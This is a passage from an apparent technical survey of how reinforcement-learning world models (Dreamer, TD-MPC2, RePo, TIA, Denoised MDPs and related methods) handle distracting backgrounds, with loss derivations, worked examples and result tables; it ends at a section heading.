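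*MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses random shifts. Its model predicts the embedding of one copy from that of the other, with a stop-gradient on the target. Another loss trains the model to predict the agent's action from the embeddings of two successive images. The weight on the KL loss starts between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and grows during training, so that the encoder learns to represent images first and the dynamics model learns later.

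Sun and colleagues argue that reconstruction fails under distraction because of an "information conflict" in which the image loss increases the information that the latent state shares with the image, while the KL loss reduces it. In their measurements on Walker Walk with video, the gradients of the two losses opposed each other more than half the time in Dreamer and three of its variants, and less than half the time in MInCo. But opposition between two losses isn't a fault in itself, since any bottleneck works by penalizing information. The important question is which information reduces the other loss enough to outweigh that penalty.

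Shifting an image by a few pixels leaves the same cars in both copies, so a loss that rewards agreement between the copies doesn't train the encoder to discard the cars. MInCo still performs well with video backgrounds, possibly because its agreement loss applies only to the encoder's embedding. Its latent state can therefore leave out parts of the embedding without increasing that loss, whereas R2-Dreamer's loss trains the latent state to match the embedding.

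### TD-MPC2 and value equivalence

TD-MPC2 makes less use of the image for its own sake. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe its aim as a "maximally useful" model, one that accurately predicts the returns that follow from a sequence of actions. From a latent state z and an action a, the model predicts the next latent state, the reward, and the value Q(z, a), which is the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Training unrolls the dynamics model for a few steps and adds up three losses at each step:

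- latent consistency, which is the self-prediction loss above, with a stop-gradient on the target;
- the error in the predicted reward;
- the error in the predicted value, where the target is the observed reward plus the model's own estimate of the value at the next step.

TD-MPC2 has no KL loss, so its training does not directly penalize storing information in the latent state. To keep training stable, it divides the latent state into groups of numbers and rescales each group so that the numbers are positive and add up to one.

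The agent then chooses actions by model-predictive control. In the usual configuration, it tries 512 three-step action sequences and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value of the final state. It narrows its search around the best 64 and repeats this six times.

The theory behind this approach is value equivalence, which Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced with co-authors. It starts from the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

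T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the policy chooses a, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, whose model predicts rewards, values and moves without redrawing the board.

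If none of the functions in the set depends on the traffic behind the walker, a model that leaves out the traffic gives the same updates as one that includes it. If the set also contains a function that counts cars, the model has to predict the cars. Value equivalence therefore makes precise the idea that a model need only predict what planning uses, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites it as a way to learn models that disregard irrelevant aspects of the environment. However, it doesn't require models to disregard them, since a perfect model of the whole scene is also value equivalent.

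Likewise, none of TD-MPC2's three losses increases if the latent state includes the position in a looping video and the dynamics model predicts that position correctly. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of the original TD-MPC. They found that it did worse than their own model with video backgrounds because its latent states "are not minimal". Hansen and colleagues didn't test TD-MPC2 with distractors. In most of their 104 tasks, the agent receives physical measurements instead of images. On the ten tasks that they also ran from images, TD-MPC2 did about as well as DreamerV3.

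### RePo's limit on image information

RePo makes removal part of the objective. Zhu and colleagues maximise the information that the latent states share with the rewards, subject to a limit ε on the information they share with the images. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so the training procedure uses bounds on them:

maximise Σ ln q(r_t | z_t) − β ( Σ KL[posterior ‖ prior] − ε )

The first sum measures how well the latent state predicts reward, and the second is Dreamer's KL loss. The weight β rises when the KL loss is above ε and falls when it is below ε.

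RePo is thus close to Dreamer without the decoder, a version that performs very badly, but it replaces the fixed penalty on information with an adjustable limit. In the worked example for Dreamer, storing one bit about the background cut the loss by 13.1 nats per frame and added at most 0.69 nats back. In RePo, storing that bit reduces the loss only if it helps to predict reward.

The objective still removes some distractors more reliably than others. Zhu and colleagues reason that distractors are unpredictable, so the posterior can contain them but the prior can't, and matching the two removes them. This works for a television showing random clips, but a fixed room or a looping video is predictable and adds little to the KL sum, just as in Dreamer. Information that fits within the allowance isn't penalized either. The objective doesn't reward keeping such distractors, but it does little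 to remove them. Returns depended heavily on the choice of ε.

RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TD-MPC and four other methods on six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues then trained a separate decoder on RePo's latent states, without letting the decoder influence them. The decoder could reconstruct the agent but very little of the background, which is some evidence that the latent states leave out the background, though they give no numerical measure. They also tested RePo on a wheeled robot that had to navigate a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of experience, the robot reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts with RePo and in none with Dreamer.

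Sun and colleagues report returns for Dreamer, RePo and MInCo on the same six tasks with and without video. The averages are:

| Method | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 809 | 255 |
| RePo | about 832 | 694 |
| MInCo | 850 | 819 |

Dreamer, RePo and MInCo do about equally well on plain backgrounds. With video backgrounds, Dreamer loses more than two thirds of its return, RePo about a sixth and MInCo almost nothing. The RePo figures for plain backgrounds come from a graph in the original paper, and the Dreamer results are for an early version.

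### What the remaining losses keep

Each of the replacement losses favours some kinds of information over others, but the information it favours is not exactly the task-relevant information. This table therefore doesn't establish that removing the decoder removes the distractors.

Self-prediction favours predictable information, so it discourages the latent state from storing randomly shuffled distractor frames but not an ordered distractor video. *CF-JEPA* reports that distractors can even cause collapse in a related family of decoder-free models.

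Contrastive losses instead train the model to pick out the image that belongs with a given latent state from a set of candidates. Sun and colleagues prove that InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss, increases the same shared information between image and latent state as reconstruction does, and they expect it to have the same weakness. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) is evidence that not all contrastive losses have this weakness. It replaces Dreamer's decoder with a contrastive loss that links latent states and actions to features of small patches in future images. The model matched Dreamer on clean images and did substantially better with distractors or video backgrounds.

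InfoNCE and the pixel loss differ in how much they reward extra detail. With 1,024 candidate images, the InfoNCE reward is at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9 nats, and more detail adds nothing once the model can pick the right image. A pixel loss gave 13.1 nats for one faint background pattern. Which details the model stores under InfoNCE would depend on the candidates. Recognising the background video is enough to choose correctly if each candidate comes from an episode with a different video, but the model has to use the walker's pose if they all show the same background.

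Reward and value losses have the opposite problem, since they may keep too little information. If an agent earns reward only for catching a ball in a cup, every reward before its first catch is zero, and a constant latent state can predict that perfectly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends reward prediction mainly for tasks where rewards are not sparse. Even with the Control Suite's more frequent rewards, Sun and colleagues found that adding their agreement loss consistently improved RePo, so reward and the KL loss alone had left out something useful.

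Self-prediction may help to fill this gap, which is one reason to combine it with reward and value prediction, as TD-MPC2 does. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) adds it to an agent without a planner and conjectures that it preserves information when the reward is uninformative. However, self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

### TD-MPC2 with unseen distractors

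A latent state that leaves out the distractors present in training may still change when new ones appear. Zhu and colleagues found this with RePo, whose encoder behaved erratically on backgrounds that were not in its training data. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in TD-MPC2. Agents were trained on clean images of six Control Suite tasks and four robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator, then tested with seven kinds of change, including new colours, moving lights, shifted cameras and background video.

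TD-MPC2 had the lowest average return of the nine methods on both sets of tasks. On the Control Suite it scored 599, compared with 635 for DreamerV3, which has a decoder. With the harder background videos, its score was close to zero. Because training used clean images, the result doesn't show whether TD-MPC2's losses would make it store a distractor, but it does show that the lack of a decoder didn't protect the encoder from unfamiliar images. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but still lists robustness as an open problem.

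Park and colleagues attribute the failure to errors at two levels. First, the unfamiliar background moves the encoder's output away from the latent states that the dynamics model learned from. Second, the planner feeds this wrong latent state into the dynamics model and then feeds each prediction back in until the end of the plan, which can compound the error. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, it would be about 3.4 times as large after three steps and 58 times as large after ten. Whether the error compounds depends on the dynamics model, since a longer plan would do no harm if each step shrank the error.

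Their remedy, VIGOR, blends random photographs into half of the training images. One loss trains the dynamics model to predict, from the latent state of a blended image, the latent states that the encoder gives for later unblended images. A second loss pulls together the encodings of the same frame with and without the photograph. On two of the robot-arm tasks, VIGOR kept 46% of its return without the first loss and 88% without the second. This fits the claim that errors in the dynamics model matter more than errors in the encoder alone, but it doesn't directly measure how errors compound. Park and colleagues also trained VIGOR with plans of three, five and ten steps. Its returns were similar with all three, but they were measured during training, not in tests with unseen distractors.

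They also added VIGOR to DreamerV3 and kept the decoder:

| Average return with unseen distractors | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |

On the Control Suite, VIGOR made far more difference than whether the model had a decoder. This is probably because VIGOR's two blended copies of an image show the same walker against different scenery, so agreement between them favours information about the walker. Shifted copies also share the same traffic. In the DreamerV3 version, the decoder has to redraw the image without the blended-in photograph, so the reconstruction loss no longer rewards storing the photograph either.

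The designer has to know in advance what kind of change to simulate. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, which changes the apparent shape of the walker itself, performance dropped sharply for every method they tested, including VIGOR.

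## Task Informed Abstractions: a second model for whatever does not predict reward

Unlike the decoder-free methods, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) keeps Dreamer's decoder, and it uses reward to decide what counts as a distractor. Fu and colleagues introduced it in 2021, in the same paper as the model-size experiment on Cheetah Run. TIA trains two world models side by side, a task model for whatever predicts reward and a distractor model for everything else. Both help reconstruct the image, but the policy uses only the task model. TIA therefore aims to separate distractors from task-relevant information rather than remove them. Earlier theoretical work had divided the state in a similar way, but without a practical method for learning the division from images.

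### The assumptions behind the split

The task model infers a latent state s⁺ and the distractor model infers a latent state s⁻, each with its own copy of Dreamer's recurrent model. The image depends on both. The reward depends on s⁺ alone, and s⁻ must contain no information about it. The two states also evolve separately:

p(s⁺′, s⁻′ | s⁺, s⁻, a) = p(s⁺′ | s⁺, a) · p(s⁻′ | s⁻, a)

This resembles the exogenous block MDP, except that both factors take the agent's actions as input. A distractor can therefore respond to actions, like an indicator light that flashes whenever a motor runs. *AD3* (2024), a later method that also trains separate models for task and distractors, differs from TIA mainly in that it infers an "implicit action" to drive the distractors instead of using the agent's own.

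In TIA, neither state can influence the other. The startled bird in Wang and colleagues' example breaks this rule, because its movement depends on the curtain, which belongs in s⁺. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this restriction as a likely reason for TIA's weak results in that paper's tests, since reward-irrelevant things often depend on reward-relevant ones. In those tests, TIA often kept everything the agent could control.

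Influence in the other direction is less of a problem, because a stray block that can knock the target off course affects future reward, so it isn't a distractor and should be in s⁺. Fu and colleagues concede that the assumption of separate dynamics may be too strong, but they expect the trained model to put strongly interacting objects in s⁺ for this reason.

### What each loss does

The task model minimises

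L⁺ = −ln p(o | s⁺, s⁻) − ln p(r | s⁺) + β KL⁺

and the distractor model minimises

L⁻ = −ln p(o | s⁺, s⁻) − λ_O ln p(o | s⁻) + λ_R max_q ln q(r | s⁻) + β KL⁻

The KL terms work as they do in Dreamer. The term that appears in both losses is joint reconstruction. Each model has a decoder that draws a complete image, ô⁺ or ô⁻, along with three extra numbers for every pixel. A small layer turns the six extra numbers at each pixel into a mask value M between 0 and 1, and the final image is

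ô = M · ô⁺ + (1 − M) · ô⁻

Where the mask M is close to 1, the pixel comes from the task model. The mask is learned along with everything else, so nobody has to label the walker's pixels in advance. Without joint reconstruction, the task model would have to learn from reward alone, which gave Dreamer too little information.

Joint reconstruction also helps keep the traffic out of the task model. In the worked example for Dreamer, a bit describing the background reduced the loss by 13.1 nats per frame. Once s⁻ contains that bit and the distractor model reconstructs the background, a second copy in s⁺ doesn't reduce the loss further and can add up to 0.69 nats of KL loss. Fu and colleagues call this "explaining away" the irrelevant features. The effect is weak, however, because according to Wang and colleagues, TIA doesn't penalise the first three nats of KL at each step. A task model below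 this limit can therefore store some of the traffic without increasing the loss.

The reward term in L⁺ works as it does in Dreamer. Without it, the agent would have no predicted rewards to train on, and s⁺ would contain whatever the distractor model did not reconstruct.

The term with λ_R is an adversarial loss that removes reward information from s⁻. A small network, q, learns to predict the reward from s⁻, while the distractor model learns to maximize q's error. The training procedure updates q several times per step. If q were updated too rarely, the distractor model could increase q's error by rearranging the reward information instead of discarding it. Without the adversarial loss, nothing would prevent s⁻ from encoding the walker as well as the traffic. The distractor model could then reconstruct the entire image, and the task model would again depend on reward alone. VIBES, the newer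 model from Freed and colleagues, also trains an adversary, but uses it to check whether the latent state has lost information needed to predict the next one.

Because the reward loss is much smaller than the image loss, Fu and colleagues set λ_R to 20,000 or 30,000 on the Control Suite, which brings the two to a similar size. In the worked example, knowing whether the reward is 0 or 1 lowered the reward loss by 0.125 nats, so at a weight of 20,000, storing that bit in s⁻ adds a penalty of 2,500 nats. With a penalty this large, even a weak link to reward is enough to keep information out of s⁻.

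The remaining term, weighted by λ_O, trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself, through an additional decoder. Without this term, s⁻ could be empty, which would satisfy the adversarial loss perfectly because an empty s⁻ contains no reward information. The task model would then have to reconstruct the whole image, and TIA would become an ordinary Dreamer with a smaller world model. The term prevents this by training the distractor model to store as much of the scene as it can, including the walker. The adversarial loss therefore has to outweigh this term to keep the walker out of s⁻.

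### Experiments on blocks, driving videos and Atari

Fu and colleagues built ManyWorld, a simulated environment in which the agent moves a blue block to a goal marked by a translucent red sphere, among similar-looking blocks. The blocks can hide one another, but they turned off collisions so the distractors could not affect the task. With two distractor blocks, they report an average return of 217 for Dreamer and 246 for TIA, which matches Dreamer's return with no distractors. Dreamer's reconstructions often confused a yellow distractor with the blue target, whereas TIA's task model reconstructed only the target and the goal.

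On the Control Suite they used greyscale videos of driving, which replaced 63% of the pixels in the walker's images and 83% in the cheetah's. TIA's two models together had about as many parameters as Dreamer's one. The last column shows agents trained on driving videos and tested on videos of people walking dogs:

| Average return | Dreamer, plain background | Dreamer, driving video | TIA, driving video | TIA, new video |
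|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 907 | 184 | 596 | 629 |
| Walker Run | 728 | 520 | 625 | 645 |
| Cheetah Run | 876 | 326 | 557 | 557 |

TIA recovered roughly half of the return that Dreamer lost to the videos, and kept that gain when the videos changed. Results varied widely across the five training runs. After a million steps, the difference from Dreamer was statistically significant on Hopper Stand (p = 0.014) but narrowly missed the usual threshold on Walker Run (0.052) and Cheetah Run (0.061). Fu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the use of 737 videos, because the agents saw each one too rarely to get used to it. When they repeated Cheetah Run with only 16 videos, the variation shrank and TIA was clearly ahead. Dreamer did worse with 16 videos than with 737, and they suggest this may be because it was memorising the backgrounds. That fits the account of Dreamer's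 loss, since a recurring background takes less capacity to store.

The second model brought no benefit, however, when the background was white noise during both training and testing. Dreamer averaged between 738 and 770 on the three tasks, and TIA between 697 and 745. The worked example suggests that Dreamer gains little from storing such noise in the first place. If a pixel flips between black and white at random, a bit recording its colour affects three values and takes 3/8 of a nat off the loss, but storing that bit can add 0.69.

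TIA also helped little on Cartpole Swingup and the ball-in-cup task, where Dreamer failed with video backgrounds. Fu and colleagues attribute this to hidden information and small objects. Adding a second model doesn't increase the weight of a ten-pixel ball in the joint reconstruction loss. Fu and colleagues also argue that TIA should never do worse than Dreamer, because it is Dreamer with an added ability. In later tests reported in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), TIA's average over three runs was well above DreamerV3's on Cheetah Run but below it on Cartpole Swingup.

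Researchers had added the distractors in all these tests by hand, so Fu and colleagues also tested TIA on six Atari games that already contain visual clutter, choosing games on which model-based agents had done badly. After 100 million steps, TIA substantially outperformed DreamerV2. On Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, it matched or beat strong agents that had no world model and had trained for twice as long. In Robotank, a tank battle, the task model's images emphasised the crosshair and the enemy radar and left out background textures.

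The Atari comparison isn't matched for size, though. TIA's task model alone had 20 million parameters, as many as DreamerV2's entire world model, and the distractor model added 12 million more. Showing that the gain came from removing reward information from the distractor model would also require testing a pair of models without the adversarial loss.

### Testing s⁻ for reward information

Fu and colleagues tested the partition more directly by comparing three reward predictions during training: one from s⁺, one from s⁻ and one that always guessed the average of past rewards. The loss for s⁺ was close to the lowest possible. The prediction from s⁻ did about as badly as guessing the average, so they concluded that s⁻ is independent of reward.

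This is reasonable evidence that the adversarial loss worked as designed, but limited evidence of a good partition. The predictor for s⁻ was the same network that the distractor model had trained against, so a new probe might find information that this one missed. An s⁻ that held no information would also pass. The test also does not measure whether s⁺ contains traffic. The main evidence that it doesn't is the task model's images, which show the agent's body without the video.

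Wang and colleagues later found that, in a scene with no added distractors, TIA's distractor model still captured a little of the robot's movement, visible in the moving texture of the ground.

### Balancing the two models

The results depend on balancing the weights λ_R and λ_O. Fu and colleagues report that if the distractor model takes over the reconstruction, the task model stops tracking the walker and the policy acts almost at random. If the task model takes over, it tries to store the whole scene, and the walker's return in their example falls to the low 400s.

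*Task Informed Abstractions* used one setting for all six Atari games, but the Control Suite needed tuning by task. The best λ_O ranged from 0.25 for the walker to 2.5 for Finger Spin, where the agent has to spin an object. The need for tuning complicates later comparisons. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024), for instance, ran TIA and four other baselines with their default settings, which treats every method alike but doesn't show what TIA could achieve with weights suited to each environment.

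A takeover by the distractor model can sustain itself. The adversarial loss works only if rewards carry information about what matters, and an untrained policy earns rare, noisy rewards. Until the first catch in the ball-in-cup task, the reward is constant, so q predicts it perfectly whatever s⁻ contains, and the distractor model can store the cup and the ball without extra penalty. The policy then receives a task state that lacks them, fails to catch the ball, and earns no reward that could correct the split. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ_R and raising λ_O slowly. That delays the takeover, but no value of λ_R can extract a signal from a constant reward. They expected TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse, and three years later *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) still described sparse-reward tasks with distractors as unsolved by earlier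 methods.

TIA's training can also fail after early progress. Wang and colleagues saw its return drop sharply, often just as the adversarial loss spiked, after which the distractor model no longer contributed to the image. They suspect that unstable adversarial training caused these collapses. Others happened without a spike, and they suggest that in those cases TIA's structure could not represent the distractor.

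### Why a mask cannot represent camera shake

Camera shake is such a distractor. Suppose the camera jerks so that everything in the image moves three pixels to the left. If only s⁻ records the jerk, the task model draws the walker three pixels too far to the right. The mask selects between the two drawings at each pixel, but it can't move either. So both states have to record the camera's position, s⁺ to draw the walker in the right place and s⁻ to draw the background correctly.

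The limitation comes from the mask, not from TIA's formal assumptions, which allow the image to be any function of s⁺ and s⁻. A single decoder that received both states could combine the walker's pose with the camera's position. But the mask also gives each model its own part of the image to reconstruct. When Wang and colleagues trained TIA on Cheetah Run with a video background and a shaking camera, its task model failed to filter out the camera's movements.

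### Independent of reward, yet part of the agent

TIA's adversarial loss checks whether s⁻ predicts reward by itself, which is a poor test when the reward depends on how two things relate to each other, as it does in Reacher. A simplified version of Reacher might place the arm and the target each on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely, and give a reward of 1 if they are on the same side. Whichever side the arm is on, the reward is 1 half the time, so the arm's position alone contains no information about the reward. The same is true of the target's position, but the two positions together determine the reward.

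A distractor model that stores the arm, but not the target, passes the adversarial test perfectly. It can also predict the arm's movement well, because it receives the agent's actions. The task model should still store the arm, since it needs the positions of both the arm and the target to predict the reward. But once the distractor model draws the arm, a second copy in s⁺ no longer improves the image. Explaining away, which was supposed to keep the traffic out of s⁺, now tends to keep the arm out too. Storing the arm in s⁺ now reduces only the reward loss, in this example by 0.125 nats per frame, which may be less than the KL penalty.

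Wang and colleagues observed this failure on Reacher Easy with a video background, using the weights that Fu and colleagues recommend. TIA treated the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. Fu and colleagues had reported better returns than Dreamer's on the same task with video, so the wrong split isn't inevitable, but the adversarial loss doesn't rule it out. The wrong split is easier to avoid on the walker, cheetah and hopper tasks because the reward depends on the agent's own height, posture or speed, so much of what s⁻ might store about the body would reveal something about the reward.

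Relying on reward can also put a distractor in s⁺. The weather in the curtain example affects the reward, so TIA has to keep it in s⁺, although the agent could ignore it. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by letting the brightness of part of the background video disturb the sensor that measures the walker's height, which also disturbed the reward. The video therefore helped to predict reward, and TIA failed to separate any of it from the task.

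## Denoised MDPs: separating by controllability as well as reward

TIA sorts information by reward alone, so it could not separate out the video that disturbed the walker's height sensor. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed Denoised MDPs, which also sort information by whether the agent's actions can influence it. In their curtain example, only the curtain meets both criteria, and everything else goes into parts of the model that the policy doesn't use. Like TIA, the method aims to separate this information within the model rather than remove it.

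### Three parts of the state

The model divides its latent state into x, y and z (this z is unrelated to the z_t in Dreamer's latent state). The parts change as follows:

x′ ~ p(x′ | x, a)

y′ ~ p(y′ | y)

z′ ~ p(z′ | x′, y′, z, a)

r = r_x + r_y

where r_x depends only on x′, and r_y only on y′. The curtain belongs in x, the weather and the plane in y, and the bird in z.

A single decoder receives all the parts and draws the whole image, so it can represent camera shake, which TIA's mask can't.

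The recorded experience contains only the total reward, so the model must learn to divide it into r_x and r_y. It predicts a Gaussian distribution for each, and training compares the sum of the two with the recorded total. The policy then learns from the predicted r_x alone. The method uses no adversarial loss, which also saves time. Wang and colleagues report that TIA took about 1.5 times as long to train.

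### Choosing the smallest x

Many models satisfy these equations and fit the data equally well. In the extreme case, x contains the whole scene, y and z are empty, and the model is an ordinary Dreamer. The equations allow this because they restrict what y and z may contain but not x.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for the model whose x carries the least information about the images, given the actions. The KL loss on x is an upper bound on that information, so they add c extra copies of it to the usual loss:

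L_recon + (1 + c) KL_x + KL_y + KL_z

L_recon covers the errors in both the images and the rewards. Because a large c would require a new learning rate each time, they train with a rescaled version:

L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y + β KL_z)

Factoring 1 + c out of the first formula gives β = 1/(1 + c), so β lies between 0 and 1. There is no extra penalty on x when β = 1, but when β = 0.125, a nat of new information in x adds eight times as much to the loss as a nat in y or z. The weight α, which balances the KL losses against reconstruction, was 1 for the Control Suite and 2 for a robot task with roughly twice as many pixels.

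An illustrative calculation shows how this loss sorts information. Take α = 1 and β = 0.125, and suppose that the model needs one bit to draw some part of the image. The table gives the KL penalty per step for storing that bit in x or in y:

| What the bit records | Penalty in x | Penalty in y |
|---|---|---|
| A background pattern that changes at random at every step | 0.69 nats | 0.09 nats |
| A limb position set by the agent's last action, which was random | 0 | 0.09 nats |
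| A background pattern fixed for the episode, after the first step | 0 | 0 |

The random background ends up in y because the loss penalizes information in y less than information in x. The limb ends up in x because only x's dynamics model receives the action, from which it can predict the limb. Training therefore requires no labels for what is controllable, but the actions must vary enough to show what they affect.

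The fixed background is a harder case. Storing it in x instead of y adds about 0.6 nats to the loss at the first step and nothing after that, compared with about 30 nats over fifty steps for the random background. The pressure to move a static room or a looping video out of x is therefore weak, as it is in RePo. Wang and colleagues weaken it further by leaving the first three nats of KL_x at each step unpenalised. They make no such allowance for y and z, to keep useful information out of the parts the policy never receives. They also tried applying the allowance only to the ordinary share of the KL loss on x, so that the extra penalty applied from the first nat. This worked too, but their published results use the simpler version.

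Lowering β strengthens the separation but adds a risk. In the table, only 0.09 nats per step keep the limb out of y, and this figure shrinks in proportion to β. If β were close to zero, the model could store the walker in y with almost no penalty, and the policy would then lack information about its own body. Denoised MDPs turns the extra penalty off (β = 1) in every environment without distractors and uses values between 0.125 and 0.5 in the others, chosen separately for each task. The paper reports that several values usually gave good results, but choosing β this way still required knowing which environments were noisy.

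### When the agent can ignore the sun

Denoised MDPs rest on the claim that an agent can ignore something that affects its reward, as long as the agent can't control it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen had proved a version of this four years earlier, in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their motivating example is a mobile phone network whose controller earns less reward when more customers have low bandwidth. Customer demand strongly affects this reward, but the controller can't change the demand.

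If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on things like demand, and an endogenous part, then any policy that is best for the endogenous reward is also best overall. The proof works backwards from the final step.

This theorem lets the agent drop the exogenous reward but not necessarily the exogenous state. Demand may still influence the endogenous reward or the network's next state, in which case the controller has to observe it. To drop y altogether, Denoised MDPs need the stronger assumption that y affects neither x nor r_x.

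Whether the sun can be dropped depends on how it enters the reward. Let "open" be 1 if the person opens the curtain and 0 otherwise, and let "sun" be 1 on a bright day and 0 on a dull one. Opening the curtain takes some effort, which the term "− open" represents in the first two rewards:

| Reward | Gain from opening | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2·open + sun − open | 1 on any day | Always open |
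| 2·open·sun − open | 1 if bright, −1 if dull | Open only on bright days |
| 2·open·sun | 2 if bright, 0 if dull | Always open |

With the first reward, a bright day adds 1 whether or not the curtain is open, so the agent can ignore the sun. With the second, the sun must be part of x, although nobody can control it, because the agent needs to know the weather to choose well. If half the days are bright, an agent that checks the weather averages 0.5 a day, while always opening the curtain and never opening it both average 0. Traffic lights, which Wang and colleagues mention as something a driver can't ignore, work the same way, since a red light matters only to a car that would otherwise drive on.

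The third reward shows that additivity is sufficient but not necessary. Although the sun multiplies the benefit of opening the curtain, opening is never the worse choice, so the agent could ignore the weather without losing reward. But no sum of r_x and r_y equals this reward, so an exact model has to put the sun in x, even though it is a distractor by the definition used here.

A trained model may also make the opposite error and leave the sun out of x when it matters. Suppose the second reward applies, and both the weather and the person's choice are random at every step. With the sun in y, the best sum of r_x and r_y is wrong by 0.5 every time, which adds 0.125 nats to a unit-variance reward loss. Moving the sun into x removes that error but adds about 0.6 nats of KL loss (ignoring the three-nat allowance), so the total loss is lower with the sun in y. The predicted r_x is then 0 whether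 the curtain is open or closed, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer either. If the weather stays the same for fifty steps, the reward error adds up to 6.25 nats while the KL penalty applies only once, so the total loss is lower with the sun in x.

Dropping an additive reward can also make learning easier. In Dietterich and colleagues' analysis, the number of trials needed to guarantee a good estimate of a policy's value grows in proportion to the variance of the return. If the exogenous and endogenous returns are independent, with variances of 9 and 1, dropping the exogenous return cuts the number of trials by a factor of ten. If the two returns tend to cancel out, dropping the exogenous one can increase the variance instead. This can't happen with y in an exact Denoised MDP, because the returns from x and y are independent.

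Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, start from the more general principle that effects shared by all available actions can't change which action is best. They run copies of a simulator from the same state with the same random events, changing only the first action, and train a model to predict how the outcomes differ. The sun cancels out of the difference under the first curtain reward but not under the second, where the difference is 2·sun − 1. Their model still takes the whole observation as input, so it removes the shared part from its predictions but not from the state. The method also requires returning to the same state repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot in a kitchen.

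### A television as signal and noise

Wang and colleagues designed one experiment to include all four kinds of information. They modified RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, by adding a large television that plays natural colour videos. Pressing a green button on the desk turns on a small lamp and gives the television picture a green tint. The agent earns reward for moving its arm close to the button, for pressing it and for the greenness of the picture.

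The same screen therefore shows both signal and noise. The tint is controllable and relevant to the reward. The video is uncontrollable but also affects the reward, since a film of a forest is greener than one of a street. The researchers also added flickering lights, a shaking camera and random drift in the button's sensor. The arm can move loose blocks on the desk, but they don't matter for the task.

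To see what each part of the model had stored, "Denoised MDPs" held one part constant and decoded a sequence from the other. Only the arm, the button, the lamp and the greenness of the screen changed in the sequence decoded from x, while the video, the camera and the lighting changed in the one from y. TIA put nothing in its distractor model, and Dreamer, which has only one state, stored everything there. The policy trained with the Denoised MDP had an average return of 628, compared with 519 for TIA and 436 for Dreamer.

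Separating a picture's tint from its content is impressive, and a pixel mask could not have done it. But the decoded images show only what the decoder uses from each part of the latent state, which may be less than the part contains. If x also encoded the video, the decoder could still use y to draw it, and the copy in x would not show in the images. A probe trained to recognise the video from x would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

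The paper tests whether the model captures the arm by further training the already trained encoders to predict the arm's nine joint positions from single images, using between 5,000 and 150,000 labelled examples. The Denoised MDP encoder gave lower errors than the encoders from Dreamer and TIA, and than one trained with a contrastive loss on the same kind of images. Because this further training changed the encoder, the result shows that the encoder was a good starting point but doesn't show that x already contained the joint positions.

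### Three control tasks with four kinds of noise

The other experiments used Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy from the Control Suite. Each method was trained five times per task, for a million steps each time. The three world models had about 7.5 million parameters each. The table gives the average return over the three tasks. It also includes CURL, a method without a world model that trains its encoder to match randomly cropped copies of the same image.

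| | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 801 | 770 | 849 | 417 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 | 478 |
| Video background and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 | 354 |
| Video background and camera jitter | 254 | 152 | 99 | 390 |

Dreamer did best with a clean background, so the Denoised MDP's additional structure didn't help when there was nothing to separate. With a video background, the Denoised MDP kept about three quarters of its clean-background return, while Dreamer kept about a quarter.

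The noisy-sensor experiment tests the additivity claim. The brightness of one patch of the video disturbed the readings for the walker's height, the cheetah's speed and the arm's distance from its target. This lowered the Denoised MDP's return by only 35 points, compared with 146 for TIA. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the disturbance's effect on the reward wasn't exactly additive. If a reward rises in proportion to speed up to a limit, for example, a bright patch adds the same amount at any speed below the limit but nothing above it. Treating the effect as additive evidently worked well enough here, but the experiment doesn't cover cases like the second curtain reward, where the uncontrollable part changes which action is best.

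Camera jitter more than halved the return, even though the camera's movement appeared only in y in the drawings. A split that looks clean therefore doesn't guarantee a high return. CURL did much better on this test, probably because a random crop shifts the image much as the jitter does. The authors point out that choosing random crops amounts to telling the method what the distractor will look like. On the other three tests, CURL was well behind the Denoised MDP.

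The advantage over TIA also depended on how the policy learned. In the table, the policies of the three world models learned from imagined rollouts. When the researchers instead trained policies on the latent states of recorded experience, using the soft actor-critic algorithm, the Denoised MDP scored 310 with a video background and TIA scored 318. The Denoised MDP still scored higher with the noisy sensor (288 against 197) and with camera jitter (187 against 127), though results varied a lot between runs.

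### The part that was hardly tested

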